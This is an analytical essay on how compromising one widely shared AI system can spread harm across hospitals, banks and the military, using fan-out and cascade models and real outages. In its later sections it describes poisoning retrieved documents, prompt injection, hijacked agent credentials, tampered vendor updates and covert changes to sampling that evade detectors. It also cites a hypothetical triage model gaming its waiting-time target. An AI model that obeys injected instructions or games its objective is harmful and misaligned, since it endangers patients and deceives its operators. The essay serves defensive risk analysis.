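# Cascading harm from one compromised AI system: finance, healthcare and military targeting

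## The argument and the terms it uses

Hospitals, banks and armed forces increasingly make decisions with the help of AI systems that many other organisations also use. Sharing a system is cheap and often sensible, but an attacker who takes control of the system may be able to alter every decision that depends on it. The harm may then reach people who have never used the system.

In a hypothetical example of cascading harm, forty emergency departments use the same triage model, a program that suggests how soon a doctor should see a new patient based on symptoms and vital signs. The vendor sends out updates from one server. One night an intruder replaces the next update with an altered copy, which works normally except that it rates a certain pattern of chest pain as less urgent than it is. By morning all forty departments have installed it. Nothing crashes and the nurses see the usual screen,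 but some patients with heart attacks sit in the waiting room for hours.

The intruder needs no exotic technique. Comiter (2019) pointed out in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, that a trained model is just a file on a computer. Even if the developer trained it correctly on clean data, an attacker can replace it with a poisoned file before it reaches the user.

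Suppose, as a made-up example, that each department sees 200 patients a day and one in a hundred has the chest-pain pattern. The altered model then produces 80 wrong ratings a day across the forty departments. If the nurses catch half of them, 40 patients a day wait too long, which adds up to 280 if a week passes before anyone finds the cause. The same tampering at a single hospital would delay one patient a day.

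### Terms

An *AI platform* is an AI model together with the data, software and access rights through which many users or organisations rely on it. The triage platform therefore includes the update server and the link to patient records as well as the model. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, uses the broader term "AI supply chain", which also includes data labelling, hardware and cloud providers, because a compromise anywhere in that chain can expose otherwise unconnected organisations. A *downstream decision* is any choice or action, by a person or a machine, that is based on the platform's output, such as a nurse's choice of which patient to send through next.

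A *compromise* occurs when an outsider or insider gains control over a system's behaviour, data or availability against its operator's wishes. Security engineers traditionally sort compromises by whether the victim loses integrity, availability or confidentiality. An *integrity attack* makes outputs wrong while the system appears to work, as in the triage case. An *availability attack* stops the system from working. Staff notice this at once and can switch to a *fallback*, a tested way of carrying on without the AI, if they have one. The two types can overlap, because wrong outputs can lead to a loss of service. Comiter describes an attack that makes a security system raise so many false alarms that its operators switch it off.

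*Theft of data or weights* is a loss of confidentiality. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. Theft doesn't change any decisions by itself, but it may expose private records and can help an attacker prepare an integrity attack. A thief with a copy of the model can use standard optimisation methods to find inputs that will fool the original.

An attacker's control also comes in degrees. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) split confidentiality and integrity into four levels each, and observe that control usually weakens as it passes from one component to the next. An attacker who can rewrite the training data at will can influence the resulting model but cannot dictate its outputs. Similarly, one who can rewrite the description of a tool that the model consults can add to what the model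 reads but cannot see or overwrite the rest. "Compromising the platform" can therefore mean replacing the whole model, as the triage intruder did, or slipping bad records into its training data, which gives the attacker far less power.

The last two terms describe how far the harm spreads. *Fan-out* is the direct effect of one compromise on all the decisions that use the system. A *cascade* is further harm that spreads from those decisions to people or institutions that never used it. The wrong ratings in the forty departments are fan-out. There is also a cascade if the delayed patients deteriorate and fill the intensive-care beds, ambulances divert to a hospital that never bought the model, and patients there wait longer as a result.

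Many writers use "cascade" to cover fan-out as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a definition from OWASP, a software-security foundation, in which a cascading failure is a single fault that spreads across AI agents and compounds into system-wide harm. Thapa and colleagues likewise count the simultaneous failure of several operators who share a model as one form of propagation. The two are worth separating because fan-out requires only that people use the same thing, while a cascade also requires a connection between those who use it and those who do not.

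### The five steps

The argument that widely shared AI systems multiply the harm of an attack runs as follows.

1. Many decisions rest on one system.
2. A compromise of that system can change many of those decisions together.
3. The changed outputs become actions before anyone stops them.
4. The harm spreads beyond the system's direct users.
5. The system is therefore worth more to an attacker.

The argument depends on some of these steps more than others. Fan-out alone could make a system worth attacking, even if the harm never spread further. But if the changed outputs never lead to actions, there is little harm to spread and little reason to attack. Each step can fail separately, and different steps fail in different industries.

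The easiest claim to support is that many decisions rest on one system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, finds that a small number of general-purpose models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, among other fields. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes hundreds of downstream applications built on a single model. The claim would be false of an industry where each firm builds its own system, which is how Comiter described self-driving cars in 2019. But firms may train their separate models on the same data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even independently developed models seem to process information in similar ways and so may share weaknesses. The claim is therefore about *shared dependence*, meaning reliance on the same model, vendor, data source or infrastructure, even if the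 products have different names.

Shared dependence does not guarantee that one compromise changes many decisions. The attacker may reach only one customer's copy, or customers may install updates weeks apart, giving the first victims time to warn the others. Some attacks also work on only one input at a time. In Comiter's best-known example, a few strips of tape make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a green light. The tape fools only the cars at that junction, so an attacker who wants to stop a city's traffic has to tape signs at all the big junctions. If every car runs the same model, the same pattern of tape will work on all of them, which makes each repetition easy, but the attacker still has to repeat the attack at each junction, which a tampered update does not require.

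Whether changed outputs become actions in time depends on how quickly people or machines act on them compared with the *detection time*, the interval between the first altered output and its discovery. The step fails if a clinician reviews each rating and overrules the bad ones, or if a *hard limit* blocks the action. A hard limit is a restriction enforced outside the model that the model cannot override, such as a maximum order size on a trading desk. Sharing a system can make detection harder or easier. One delayed patient a day looks like bad luck to any single hospital, but anyone who pooled the forty hospitals' records would notice 40 a day.

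Two things favour the attacker in this race. First, developers are building products meant for quick automated decisions. In September 2026 TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model for tasks such as routing requests and classifying content, and Cloudflare and OpenAI have similar products. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) reports that researchers showed shortly after Jev's release that they could manipulate its decisions. These products do let developers add explicit rules around the model's predictions, so a developer who thinks of it can set a hard limit. Second, the attacker can wait. Comiter warned that an enemy who has found a way to fool a military system may save it for the most important moment, in which case the defender would see nothing wrong until the harm was done.

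The evidence is thinnest on harm that spreads beyond a system's direct users. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid, in which each step is believable. An attacker corrupts a document that an AI assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, and other tools slow the recovery by reusing the same wrong information. Of the 226 sources the survey retained, 23 dealt with spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. These figures count publications, not incidents, and the survey attributes the gap to how hard such cascades are to observe.

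A cascade will also fail to start where the users have few connections or plenty of slack. Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), discuss a set of triage assistants that all run on one clinical model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They expect only mild contagion, because the assistants do not infect one another. They see more danger in a *common shock*, one event that hits every user of a shared system at once, combined with recommendations that staff act on before anyone reviews them and that nobody can then undo. If they are right, the forty-hospital case has a large fan-out but perhaps little cascading. Overcrowding would have to reach the forty-first hospital through beds and ambulances, and a region with spare capacity might absorb it.

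The claim about the system's value to an attacker fails if its protection grows faster than that value. A vendor that serves a whole industry can afford better security than any of its customers could, as Comiter acknowledged. Attacking such a vendor also draws the attention of police and governments, which a gang seeking a ransom has good reason to avoid. Nagaraj and Lee accept this objection and build it into their model, in which a system becomes the attacker's best target only above a certain number of users.

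### Where the argument comes from

Comiter made an early version of the first half of the argument in a report that warned of AI "monocultures", in which a successful attack on a shared model would compromise every application that uses it. Comiter saw the same weakness in the US military's plans to share training data between programmes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways later took up the point about action in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo on military decision support for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They argue that a compromise can pass directly into decisions to use force, even where a human formally remains in control.

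Nagaraj and Lee's monograph, dated August 2026, added the attacker's side of the calculation. Earlier chapters treat the shock as random, while a later one attributes it to an opponent who studies the defender's design before choosing where to strike. Nagaraj and Lee present the work as preliminary, and they chose every number in it to illustrate how the mechanism behaves. They did not estimate any of them from a real deployment. The monograph shows that the five steps are consistent with one another, but not that they hold.

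### Attack, accident and misbehaviour

A shared AI system can go wrong without anyone attacking it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes attacks on AI systems as intentional harm, and AI failures and lapses of human oversight as unintentional harm. The argument here requires one more division within unintentional harm.

If the triage vendor's own engineers ship a badly calibrated update that underrates chest pain, that is an accident, a fault nobody wanted in a system that otherwise does its job. Alternatively, the vendor might have trained the model to keep waiting times short, and the model might have learned that rating patients as less urgent improves its score. In that case nobody attacked the system and no component broke, but it pursues something other than what its operators intended, which AI researchers call misalignment.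 Rosen and Anderson-Samways also keep misalignment separate from adversarial compromise because the remedies differ. Better security on the update server would stop an intruder but would not fix a badly chosen training goal.

Nagaraj and Lee give the most exact account of what separates an attack from an accident. They describe a harmful event by its channel (how it enters), its payload (what it does once inside) and its trigger (what determines when and where it strikes). An accident and an attack can share a channel and a payload, but they differ in the trigger. An attacker chooses the timing and target in response to how the defender has arranged its systems, whereas in an accident both are unrelated to that arrangement.

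From the outside, an attack on an AI system can look identical to an ordinary failure. When an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, its software had failed to detect a person in the road. Comiter used the crash as an example because an attack would have taken the same form. Operators also find it hard to tell sabotage from poor performance when nobody fully understands a model's inner workings, so sabotage takes longer to detect.

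Accidents are useful as evidence because of this resemblance. Motive doesn't change how many hospitals depend on the vendor, how far an update reaches, how quickly nurses act on a rating, or whether a nearby hospital can take the overflow. A bad update tests all of these. In Nagaraj and Lee's mathematics, an accidental event is just a common shock.

An accident is an imperfect test of what an attacker could do. It happens at a random moment and nobody is trying to conceal it, so it probably understates the harm a careful attacker could cause. It may also overstate the attacker's reach, because a faulty update goes to every customer through the vendor's own distribution system, while an intruder who has corrupted one data source may only slightly change some of the outputs.

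Accidents provide almost no evidence about whether wide use attracts attackers, because nobody chooses which system a fault such as a bad update will hit. The record of real attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nagaraj and Lee describe past cyber incidents as largely criminal, aimed at the edges of the financial system and absorbed without lasting damage. Criminals seeking profit have good reason to avoid the best-defended target, but a state seeking disruption may not, so a long run of ordinary crime is little guide to what such a state would do.

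This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it means that a lack of past incidents is evidence neither for the claim nor against it. Attackers' choices would be better evidence, such as cases where they passed over an easier victim to reach a supplier that many victims shared, or could have attacked such a supplier but did not.

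## How decisions that share one system fail together

Testing two of the five steps requires no knowledge of attackers. Whether many decisions rest on one system, and whether harm spreads beyond that system's users, depend on what the users share and how they are linked. An accident exposes both, and calculations can partly reveal them.

### What users can share

Suppose two hospitals in one city want to avoid relying on the same triage vendor, so each buys from a different company. The two products may still have a lot in common. Both companies may have built on the same general-purpose model, or trained their own models on the same public patient records, including the same mislabelled cases. Both products may read laboratory results from one regional data feed, run on one cloud provider's computers, and use the same free software library to convert the readings into model inputs. Thapa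 and colleagues list further layers, such as the documents a model looks up while it works and the channel that delivers its updates.

The kind of failure the hospitals share depends on which layer the fault is in. If the cloud provider goes down, both products stop, everybody notices, and service resumes when the cloud does. If the data feed starts sending results in the wrong units, both products misjudge the same patients within minutes while appearing to work normally. Mislabelled training cases have a similar effect for much longer, because the error stays in the model until someone retrains it. A second vendor reliably protects the city only against problems inside the first, such as a bankruptcy or an intruder on its update server.

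Even separate vendors can fail at the same time. Tauschek reports in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all confirmed service interruptions within the same few hours on 3 September 2026, and that outside monitors recorded a shorter burst of failures at Google's Gemini. The overlap doesn't prove a common cause. The companies might depend on the same supplier, people locked out of one service might have overloaded the next, or the timing might have been chance. Whatever the cause, a business that kept a second subscription as its fallback could have lost both services.

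*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report by researchers at the University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group published on 23 November 2026, names two forms of shared dependence. *Concentration* means that organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, as the two hospitals on one cloud do, so one disruption reaches all of them. *Correlation* means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic, even though no common supplier has broken down. This can happen when two independently trained models have the same blind spot. Correlation is harder to spot because there is no outage to investigate. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that the pattern may become visible only when complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits accumulate at different companies.

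The report also sorts AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, says the zones range from limited losses that existing insurance can in principle cover to systemic losses whose causes and scale hardly anyone could determine in advance. A known fault in a shared triage update would fall in between, because it has an identifiable cause but affects many organisations at once.

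This is a study of expert opinion. The St. Gallen researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September 2026. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study does not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. Insurers are well placed to think about such failures because their business depends on losses not all happening at once, but for the same reason they are likely to worry about them more than most.

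The report treats insurability as a test of whether AI risks remain manageable, and lists three possible early warnings that can be checked: rising premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions. Cueto cites a Reuters story from August 2026 in which insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, not adding exclusions. That is mildly reassuring about one of the three signs, though insurers had seen few large AI losses to learn from.

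### How often separate models make the same mistake

Researchers worried about correlated decisions before today's language models existed. They call the problem *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single variety, which a single disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own judgement or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm alone. They proved that even when the algorithm works as intended, both firms can have good reason to choose it and yet, between them, hire worse people than if both had used their own judgement. This is because a shared ranking removes the chance that one firm will hire a good applicant whom the other overlooked.

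In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied how often the same individual gets a bad outcome from every system they encounter. They found that training the systems on the same data made this more common.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that guessed at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture erred together more often. But the larger and more accurate models also made strongly correlated errors when their makers and architectures differed, so someone who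 buys two leading models for safety may still get the same error from both.

Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers used a measure that discounts this agreement. They found that the models' mistakes still grew more alike as their abilities improved.

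Some of that similarity may come from the tests. If a leaderboard's answer key contains an error, every good model will give the right answer and all of them will appear to make the same mistake. Some questions would also mislead people as well as models. Newer models have since outperformed the ones tested in both studies. If models' errors have continued to become more alike as ability improves, the current leading models should make more similar errors than those of 2025, but that is an extrapolation.

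Buyers can test for shared failures in their own field. TeckNexus' *Model Redundancy Doesn’t Mean Safety*, an account of a study of failures in 67 models, advises them to ask whether the models in a system differ in training data, technique and ancestry, since several products may be adaptations of one underlying model. It also recommends testing with cases likely to make every model of a given kind fail. Overall accuracy scores don't show whether failures overlap, because two models that are each 95% accurate may fail on the same cases or on different ones.

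A second opinion catches fewer errors when both models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two triage models each misjudge 5 patients in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about 1 patient in 400. If the second model is wrong in 40% of the cases where the first is, both are wrong about 1 patient in 50. The second model still helps, but it lets through eight times as many errors as a buyer who assumed independence would expect.

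Correlated errors are only limited evidence that an attack on one model will also compromise another. They suggest that an input that fools one model is more likely than usual to fool another. But if two vendors share nothing except their models' blind spots, an intruder who replaces one vendor's update does not affect the other vendor's model.

### Why more users do not dilute a shared risk

Ordinary insurance works because house fires are mostly independent, so an insurer with 100,000 houses can predict its yearly claims quite closely. In their monograph, Nagaraj and Lee prove that losses stop being predictable in this way when the same shock hits many users of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as giving answers). The views are their own, not the Federal Reserve's, and their numbers are again only illustrations.

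They divide the harm to each user into two parts. One part comes from the user's own bad luck, is independent of other users' luck, and averages μ. The other comes from a common shock, such as a bad model update, which happens with probability p and then does an average harm of M to each user.

To describe the bad cases they use *expected shortfall*, a standard measure in finance. Line up all the possible outcomes from best to worst, take the worst few, and average them. The symbol τ sets how many count as "the worst few". With τ = 0.99, expected shortfall is the average over the worst 1% of outcomes. As the number of users grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per user settles at

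M·p/(1−τ) + μ

whereas the ordinary expected harm is only M·p + μ. The formula holds when the shock is rarer than the slice of bad outcomes in question, meaning that p is no larger than 1−τ.

If M = 100, p = 0.005, τ = 0.99 and μ = 1, and one outcome is one month, the shock comes in one month out of 200 and the expected harm per user is 1.5. In the worst 1% of months, half have the shock and a harm of 101, and the other half are ordinary months with a harm of about 1, so the average is 51. The formula does not include the number of users, so adding users cannot lower this average.

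By comparison, suppose each user has their own system, with the same 0.5% chance of the same failure, and the systems fail independently. For simplicity, we take the ordinary harm to be exactly 1 each month. The average harm per user in the worst 1% of months is then as follows.

| Number of users | Each on its own system | All on one system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 51 |
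| 100,000 | 1.6 | 51 |

The expected harm is 1.5 in every cell of this table. If a shared system is no more likely to fail than the separate ones were, sharing it doesn't increase the total harm over many years but concentrates it in a few months. This is worse if society copes less well with one large disaster than with many small failures. That is usually the case in medicine, because a hospital can't send its overflow to a neighbouring hospital that has the same problem.

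A shared system may also be safer than the ones it replaces. If a large vendor's better engineers make failure ten times rarer, the expected harm falls from 1.5 to 1.05, so the average user is better off. The average harm in the worst 1% of months also falls, from 51 to 6, but for 1,000 users that is still well above the 2.2 they would face on separate systems. The shared system would have to be about forty times less likely to fail than each separate one to match them in those months. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities for real AI systems. People who disagree about whether a shared system is "safer" may therefore be disagreeing about whether expected harm or harm in the worst months matters more.

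The theorem is less surprising than it may look, because Nagaraj and Lee assume that a shock hits everyone together and then prove that spreading the risk does not remove it. Credit-risk modellers have long had the same result for loans that all suffer in one recession. The theorem adds a precise account of which part of the risk disappears when it is spread widely and which part remains. In practice, the hard part is determining how large M and p are.

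The most natural objection is that users of the same model differ, so a fault that ruins the ratings in one place may be harmless in another. One hospital treats mainly elderly patients and another mainly children. Each writes its own instructions for the model (its prompt), and some train it further on their own records (fine-tuning).

The objection is right, and Nagaraj and Lee's model accounts for it by giving each user a number for how strongly the common shock affects them. The size of the shock's effect depends on the average of these numbers. If local differences mean that the shock does only 30% of its full damage on average, the figure for the worst 1% of months in the example falls from 51 to 16. This is a big improvement, but the figure still doesn't fall as more users join, and it is still about fourteen times the expected harm, which is now 1.15. Local differences would remove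 the problem completely only if they reduced the average effect to zero.

The protection that differences between users provide depends on which layer contains the fault. A hospital's own prompt may well prevent an attack that relies on a particular phrase, but it doesn't protect against a cloud failure or a wrong reading in the data feed. Fine-tuning changes only some of a model's behaviour, so it could remove a planted fault or leave it intact. Differences between users can also make a fault harder to find. If the altered ratings vary slightly across forty hospitals, the pattern is less obvious to an analyst who pools the records.

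### When harm spreads from one user to the next

In the cases described so far, every victim used the faulty system. In a cascade, something carries the harm to others, such as a shared ward, a payment that doesn't arrive or a message from one AI agent to another. Nagaraj and Lee's second result concerns the point at which this spread becomes uncontrolled. They model agents that pass a compromise to one another, but the same mathematics applies to any chain of organisations.

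How far trouble spreads depends on the *branching ratio*, β, which is the average number of connections each member has multiplied by the chance that trouble passes along any one of them. If each hospital is linked to five others and passes its overcrowding to each with probability 0.1, β is 0.5. If the probability is 0.3, β is 1.5.

Below 1, each case causes on average less than one new case, and the chain dies out. A single starting fault then affects 1/(1−β) members in all, counting itself, which is 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.9, however large the network. Above 1 the chain can keep growing until it runs out of fresh members to hit. The share it reaches, S, is the solution of

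S = 1 − exp(−βS)

A member escapes only if no affected member passes the trouble on to it. Trouble reaches a member βS times on average, so if arrivals are random, the chance that it never arrives is exp(−βS). That chance must equal the share who escape, 1 − S. Solving 1 − S = exp(−βS) gives S of about 0.58 at β = 1.5 and 0.80 at β = 2.

The number of members affected rises abruptly around β = 1. In a network of 10,000 members, a single fault at β = 0.9 affects about 10 of them on average. At β = 1.1, an outbreak that takes hold affects roughly 1,760. So a modest change, such as hospitals having fewer spare beds in winter, could turn a local problem into a regional one, and it would be hard to tell beforehand how close the network was to the threshold.

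An outbreak doesn't always take hold, even when β is above 1. With one starting point, the chance that it does is also S, so at β = 1.5 it dies out about 42% of the time. But if a common shock, such as a faulty update, starts trouble at once in forty places scattered at random through a large network, the chance that all forty outbreaks die out is practically zero. Below the threshold, forty starting points still cause forty short chains. At β = 0.5, about 80 hospitals are affected instead of 40, as long as the chains don't overlap.

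The model assumes a very large network with random links. Real networks tend to have a few heavily connected hubs, which models of contagion between banks try to represent, and trouble that reaches a hub spreads further than β alone would suggest. The model also treats each member as either affected or not, whereas a hospital can be just slightly busier than usual. The threshold is best read as a warning that spreading harm can grow suddenly, not as a forecast for a particular city.

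Harm can also feed back through the whole group. Nagaraj and Lee model this by adding a fraction λ of the others' average harm to each member's own. If the others suffer 10 more units of harm on average and λ is 0.5, each member suffers 5 more, which raises the average again. Together, these rounds multiply the initial harm by 1/(1−λ), the *social multiplier*. At λ = 0.5 harm doubles, so the 51 in the earlier example becomes 102 and the expected harm of 1.5 becomes 3. At λ = 0.8 harm is five times as large.

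Nagaraj and Lee add that this kind of feedback only enlarges an existing risk. With no common shock, a large group that reacts to itself suffers more harm on average, but its bad months are hardly worse than its normal ones. The exception is a group that reacts more strongly when conditions are bad. Suppose λ is 0 in calm times but jumps to 0.9 in one month out of 200, when every member is under pressure and starts copying the others. In that month, an ordinary harm of 1 becomes 10 for all of them at once, even if they share no model, vendor or data.

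Nagaraj and Lee discuss an experiment in which Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic study of herding among finance professionals, using language models instead of people. The models followed their own private information between 61% and 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the humans. They followed the crowd against that information in at most 9% of decisions, compared with roughly 20% for the humans, which suggests a low λ. But when Hansen and Lee explicitly instructed the models to maximise profit, they began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, and sometimes when it wasn't. The strength of the herding therefore depends partly on what the operator tells the model. The case of the group with no shared model depends entirely on whether herding gets stronger under stress, which nobody has yet tested.

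Cueto cites research by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics on the hundred largest US companies. These companies now describe 24% more links where one risk can cause another than they did in 2019, and the researchers attribute the rise to AI adoption and dependence on suppliers. That fits the idea that organisations are becoming more tightly linked and that β is rising, though companies could also be reporting more links because they look for them more thoroughly.

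### What the accidents show

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is a clear recent example of shared failure, although it did not involve a compromised AI system. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting intruders on Windows computers. The update made the computers crash, and crash again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million devices had stopped working, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

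Those devices were less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but they did so much damage because their owners included airlines, hospitals and banks. These organisations had all bought the same product, often on the advice that careful organisations should, and people who had never heard of CrowdStrike missed flights and medical appointments. The outage is good evidence that many important activities can depend on one supplier, and that its failure can harm people who are not its customers. It also shows how much the outcome depends on the customer, since Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover, while most other large US airlines were largely back to normal within a day or two.

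The CrowdStrike outage was not directly related to AI, as Cueto notes, but the St. Gallen and Zurich researchers use it as an example of shared dependence on technology. The update was a file of detection settings that the program couldn't read properly, so the program crashed. This was an availability failure, and everyone knew within minutes that something was wrong. An update that made a medical model slightly less accurate could spread through the same sort of channel without anyone raising the alarm. The outage is therefore a good guide to how far a bad update can reach, but not to how long it would take to find.

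AI's role in the outages of November 2026 is less straightforward. Within about a week, flights across the United States stopped, customers of several large banks couldn't make transactions, and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency failed. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials ruled out the coordinated cyberattack many people had suspected. The failures turned out to have different causes.

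The flights were apparently grounded by an engineering accident. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Trust, but prepare* the government's explanation that workers were replacing old copper wires with optical fibre when a network problem overwhelmed older equipment, and the trouble spread until flights stopped nationwide. If that is correct, AI was not involved, but one fault still spread through a connected system and affected passengers who had no say in how it worked.

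AI did contribute to the failures at the banks and the NSA, though indirectly. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws in software, and technical staff have been hurrying to fix these flaws before attackers with similar tools can use them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched fixes were linked to the NSA and banking outages. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that week. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully.

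On this account, the AI's findings may have been correct, and the harm came from people who acted on them in a hurry. The bank outages therefore don't fit neatly into the argument about shared systems. If the three banks installed the same faulty patch, they shared a component, as CrowdStrike's customers did. If each bank broke its own systems with a different patch, they shared the pressure to patch quickly, because AI tools expose flaws in everybody's software at about the same time. In that case, buying different software would not have helped much, since the banks would have been just as rushed to repair it.

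## How an AI system is compromised and what changes downstream

CrowdStrike's faulty update spread so widely because CrowdStrike itself sent it out. An attacker first has to gain access, and the type of access largely determines how many downstream decisions change, whether they change together and how precisely the attacker can steer them. An attacker who can replace the triage system's model can choose the ratings in all forty departments, while one who can only type into the symptom box may get one patient misjudged.

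*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) found that most earlier surveys classify attacks and defences by technique and leave out the harm each attack can do to people.

### Inputs and shared documents

The attack that affects the fewest decisions alters a single input. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain that this can work because training infers a model's decision rules from data and nobody writes them, so every model responds to some inputs in ways its developers have never examined. An attacker might find a way of wording symptoms that makes a heart attack look like indigestion. As with the taped stop signs, the attacker has to repeat the work for each wrong rating. The attacker also can't choose the exact rating, because it still depends on the rest of the patient's record. And the odd wording stays in the system's logs, where an investigator can find it.

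An attack reaches much further if it alters something that many users' systems read. Many AI products search a collection of documents before they answer and add the relevant passages to the user's question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose the assistants in all forty emergency departments look up the same regional guideline on chest pain, and an intruder edits it. Nobody has to install anything, so the ratings can change in every department within minutes. With the earlier figures, the edit could affect 80 patients a day, the same number as the tampered update.

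A false passage gives the intruder less control than the update did. The search step may not retrieve it, it is only one part of what the model reads, and the model may have learned the correct information in training.

The edit could be a false statement, such as a wrong threshold for a blood test. The assistant then works as designed, but with bad information. The edit could also be an instruction, which can work because language models don't reliably separate text they should obey from text they should only consult. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, points out that emails, web pages and replies from other software can also carry hostile instructions. Attackers can use the same approach on live data, for example by planting fake headlines that trading agents read.

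Defenders have one advantage because staff can read the guideline too. A doctor who consults it may spot the wrong threshold, and one correction then fixes it for all forty departments. But the error can remain in patient records after the correction. If the assistants have spent a week writing summaries into those records based on the false guideline, other software will keep reading them, since one AI system's output often becomes another's input, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note.

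### Tools and credentials

Whoever controls an AI agent can do whatever its accounts and passwords allow. Lorica argues that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a stronger one in a closed environment. An attacker who takes over a scheduling agent can disrupt one clinic if the agent only has access to that clinic's calendar, or a whole hospital group at once if it has administrator rights across the group. Computers normally log such actions, but if the agent uses an employee's account, the actions will appear in the log as the employee's.

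In October 2026 thieves stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using the company's own AI tool in the attack. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incident report that Binance published on 3 November. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer worked on and with whom.

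In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, on behalf of a fake company. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, they asked the engineer to download a coding test containing malicious software. On 20 October they used this engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.

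The theft came nine days later. The attackers used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises transfers out of Binance's wallets by signing them. Within four minutes they had taken more than 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, and they then took bitcoin and other currencies. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that they were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft, while Binance was trying to lock down its systems. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

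In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the novelty was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. The rest of the attack relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, none of which required an AI model. Segal called it the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with the AI tools that companies use.

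That assessment fits the timeline. The AI tool helped the attackers get from one computer to two more, and none of these accounts describes it giving anyone a wrong answer. So in this theft the AI tool was a route into a company, rather than a compromised platform that altered many decisions at once. One compromise led to a large number of false transfers because many wallets depended on the signing service, which was apparently ordinary software.

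Segal also pointed out that employees who begin to suspect a job interview was fake can report it only by admitting they were job hunting. This gives them a reason to keep quiet, which can delay detection. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance.

### Updates from the vendor

An intruder in the vendor's update channel can change any part of the product for every customer who installs the update. *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this danger to the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which a tampered update to a network-management program affected about 18,000 organisations. The intruders inserted their code before SolarWinds applied its digital signature, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong. About nine months passed between the first tampered updates and their discovery.

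The SolarWinds intruders used only a small part of this reach. To spy on a victim, they had to break further into its network, and US officials counted nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies where they did. An attacker who tampered with a triage model would not need this second stage, because the model would produce wrong ratings wherever staff used it.

Attackers have already compromised the update channel of at least one widely used AI product. In July 2025 an intruder inserted instructions to delete users' files into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Amazon said the release went out to customers but that a syntax error stopped the instructions from running.

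Yao and colleagues tested a subtler alteration. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and separate software then picks one. They changed that software to favour certain words. In credit assessments by a fairly small model, favourable words rose from about 6 to about 11 in every 500 word-pieces, and none of six automatic detectors raised an alarm. Checking the model's file would not have revealed the change, because the file was unaltered.

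However, these results are only about wording. Yao and colleagues did not measure whether any credit rating changed, and a slightly warmer paragraph above the same rating might not affect any loans. They go too far in concluding that, because all such models pick words in the same way, using several vendors cannot reduce the risk. The same alteration may work on every vendor's software, but the attacker still has to break into each vendor to make it.

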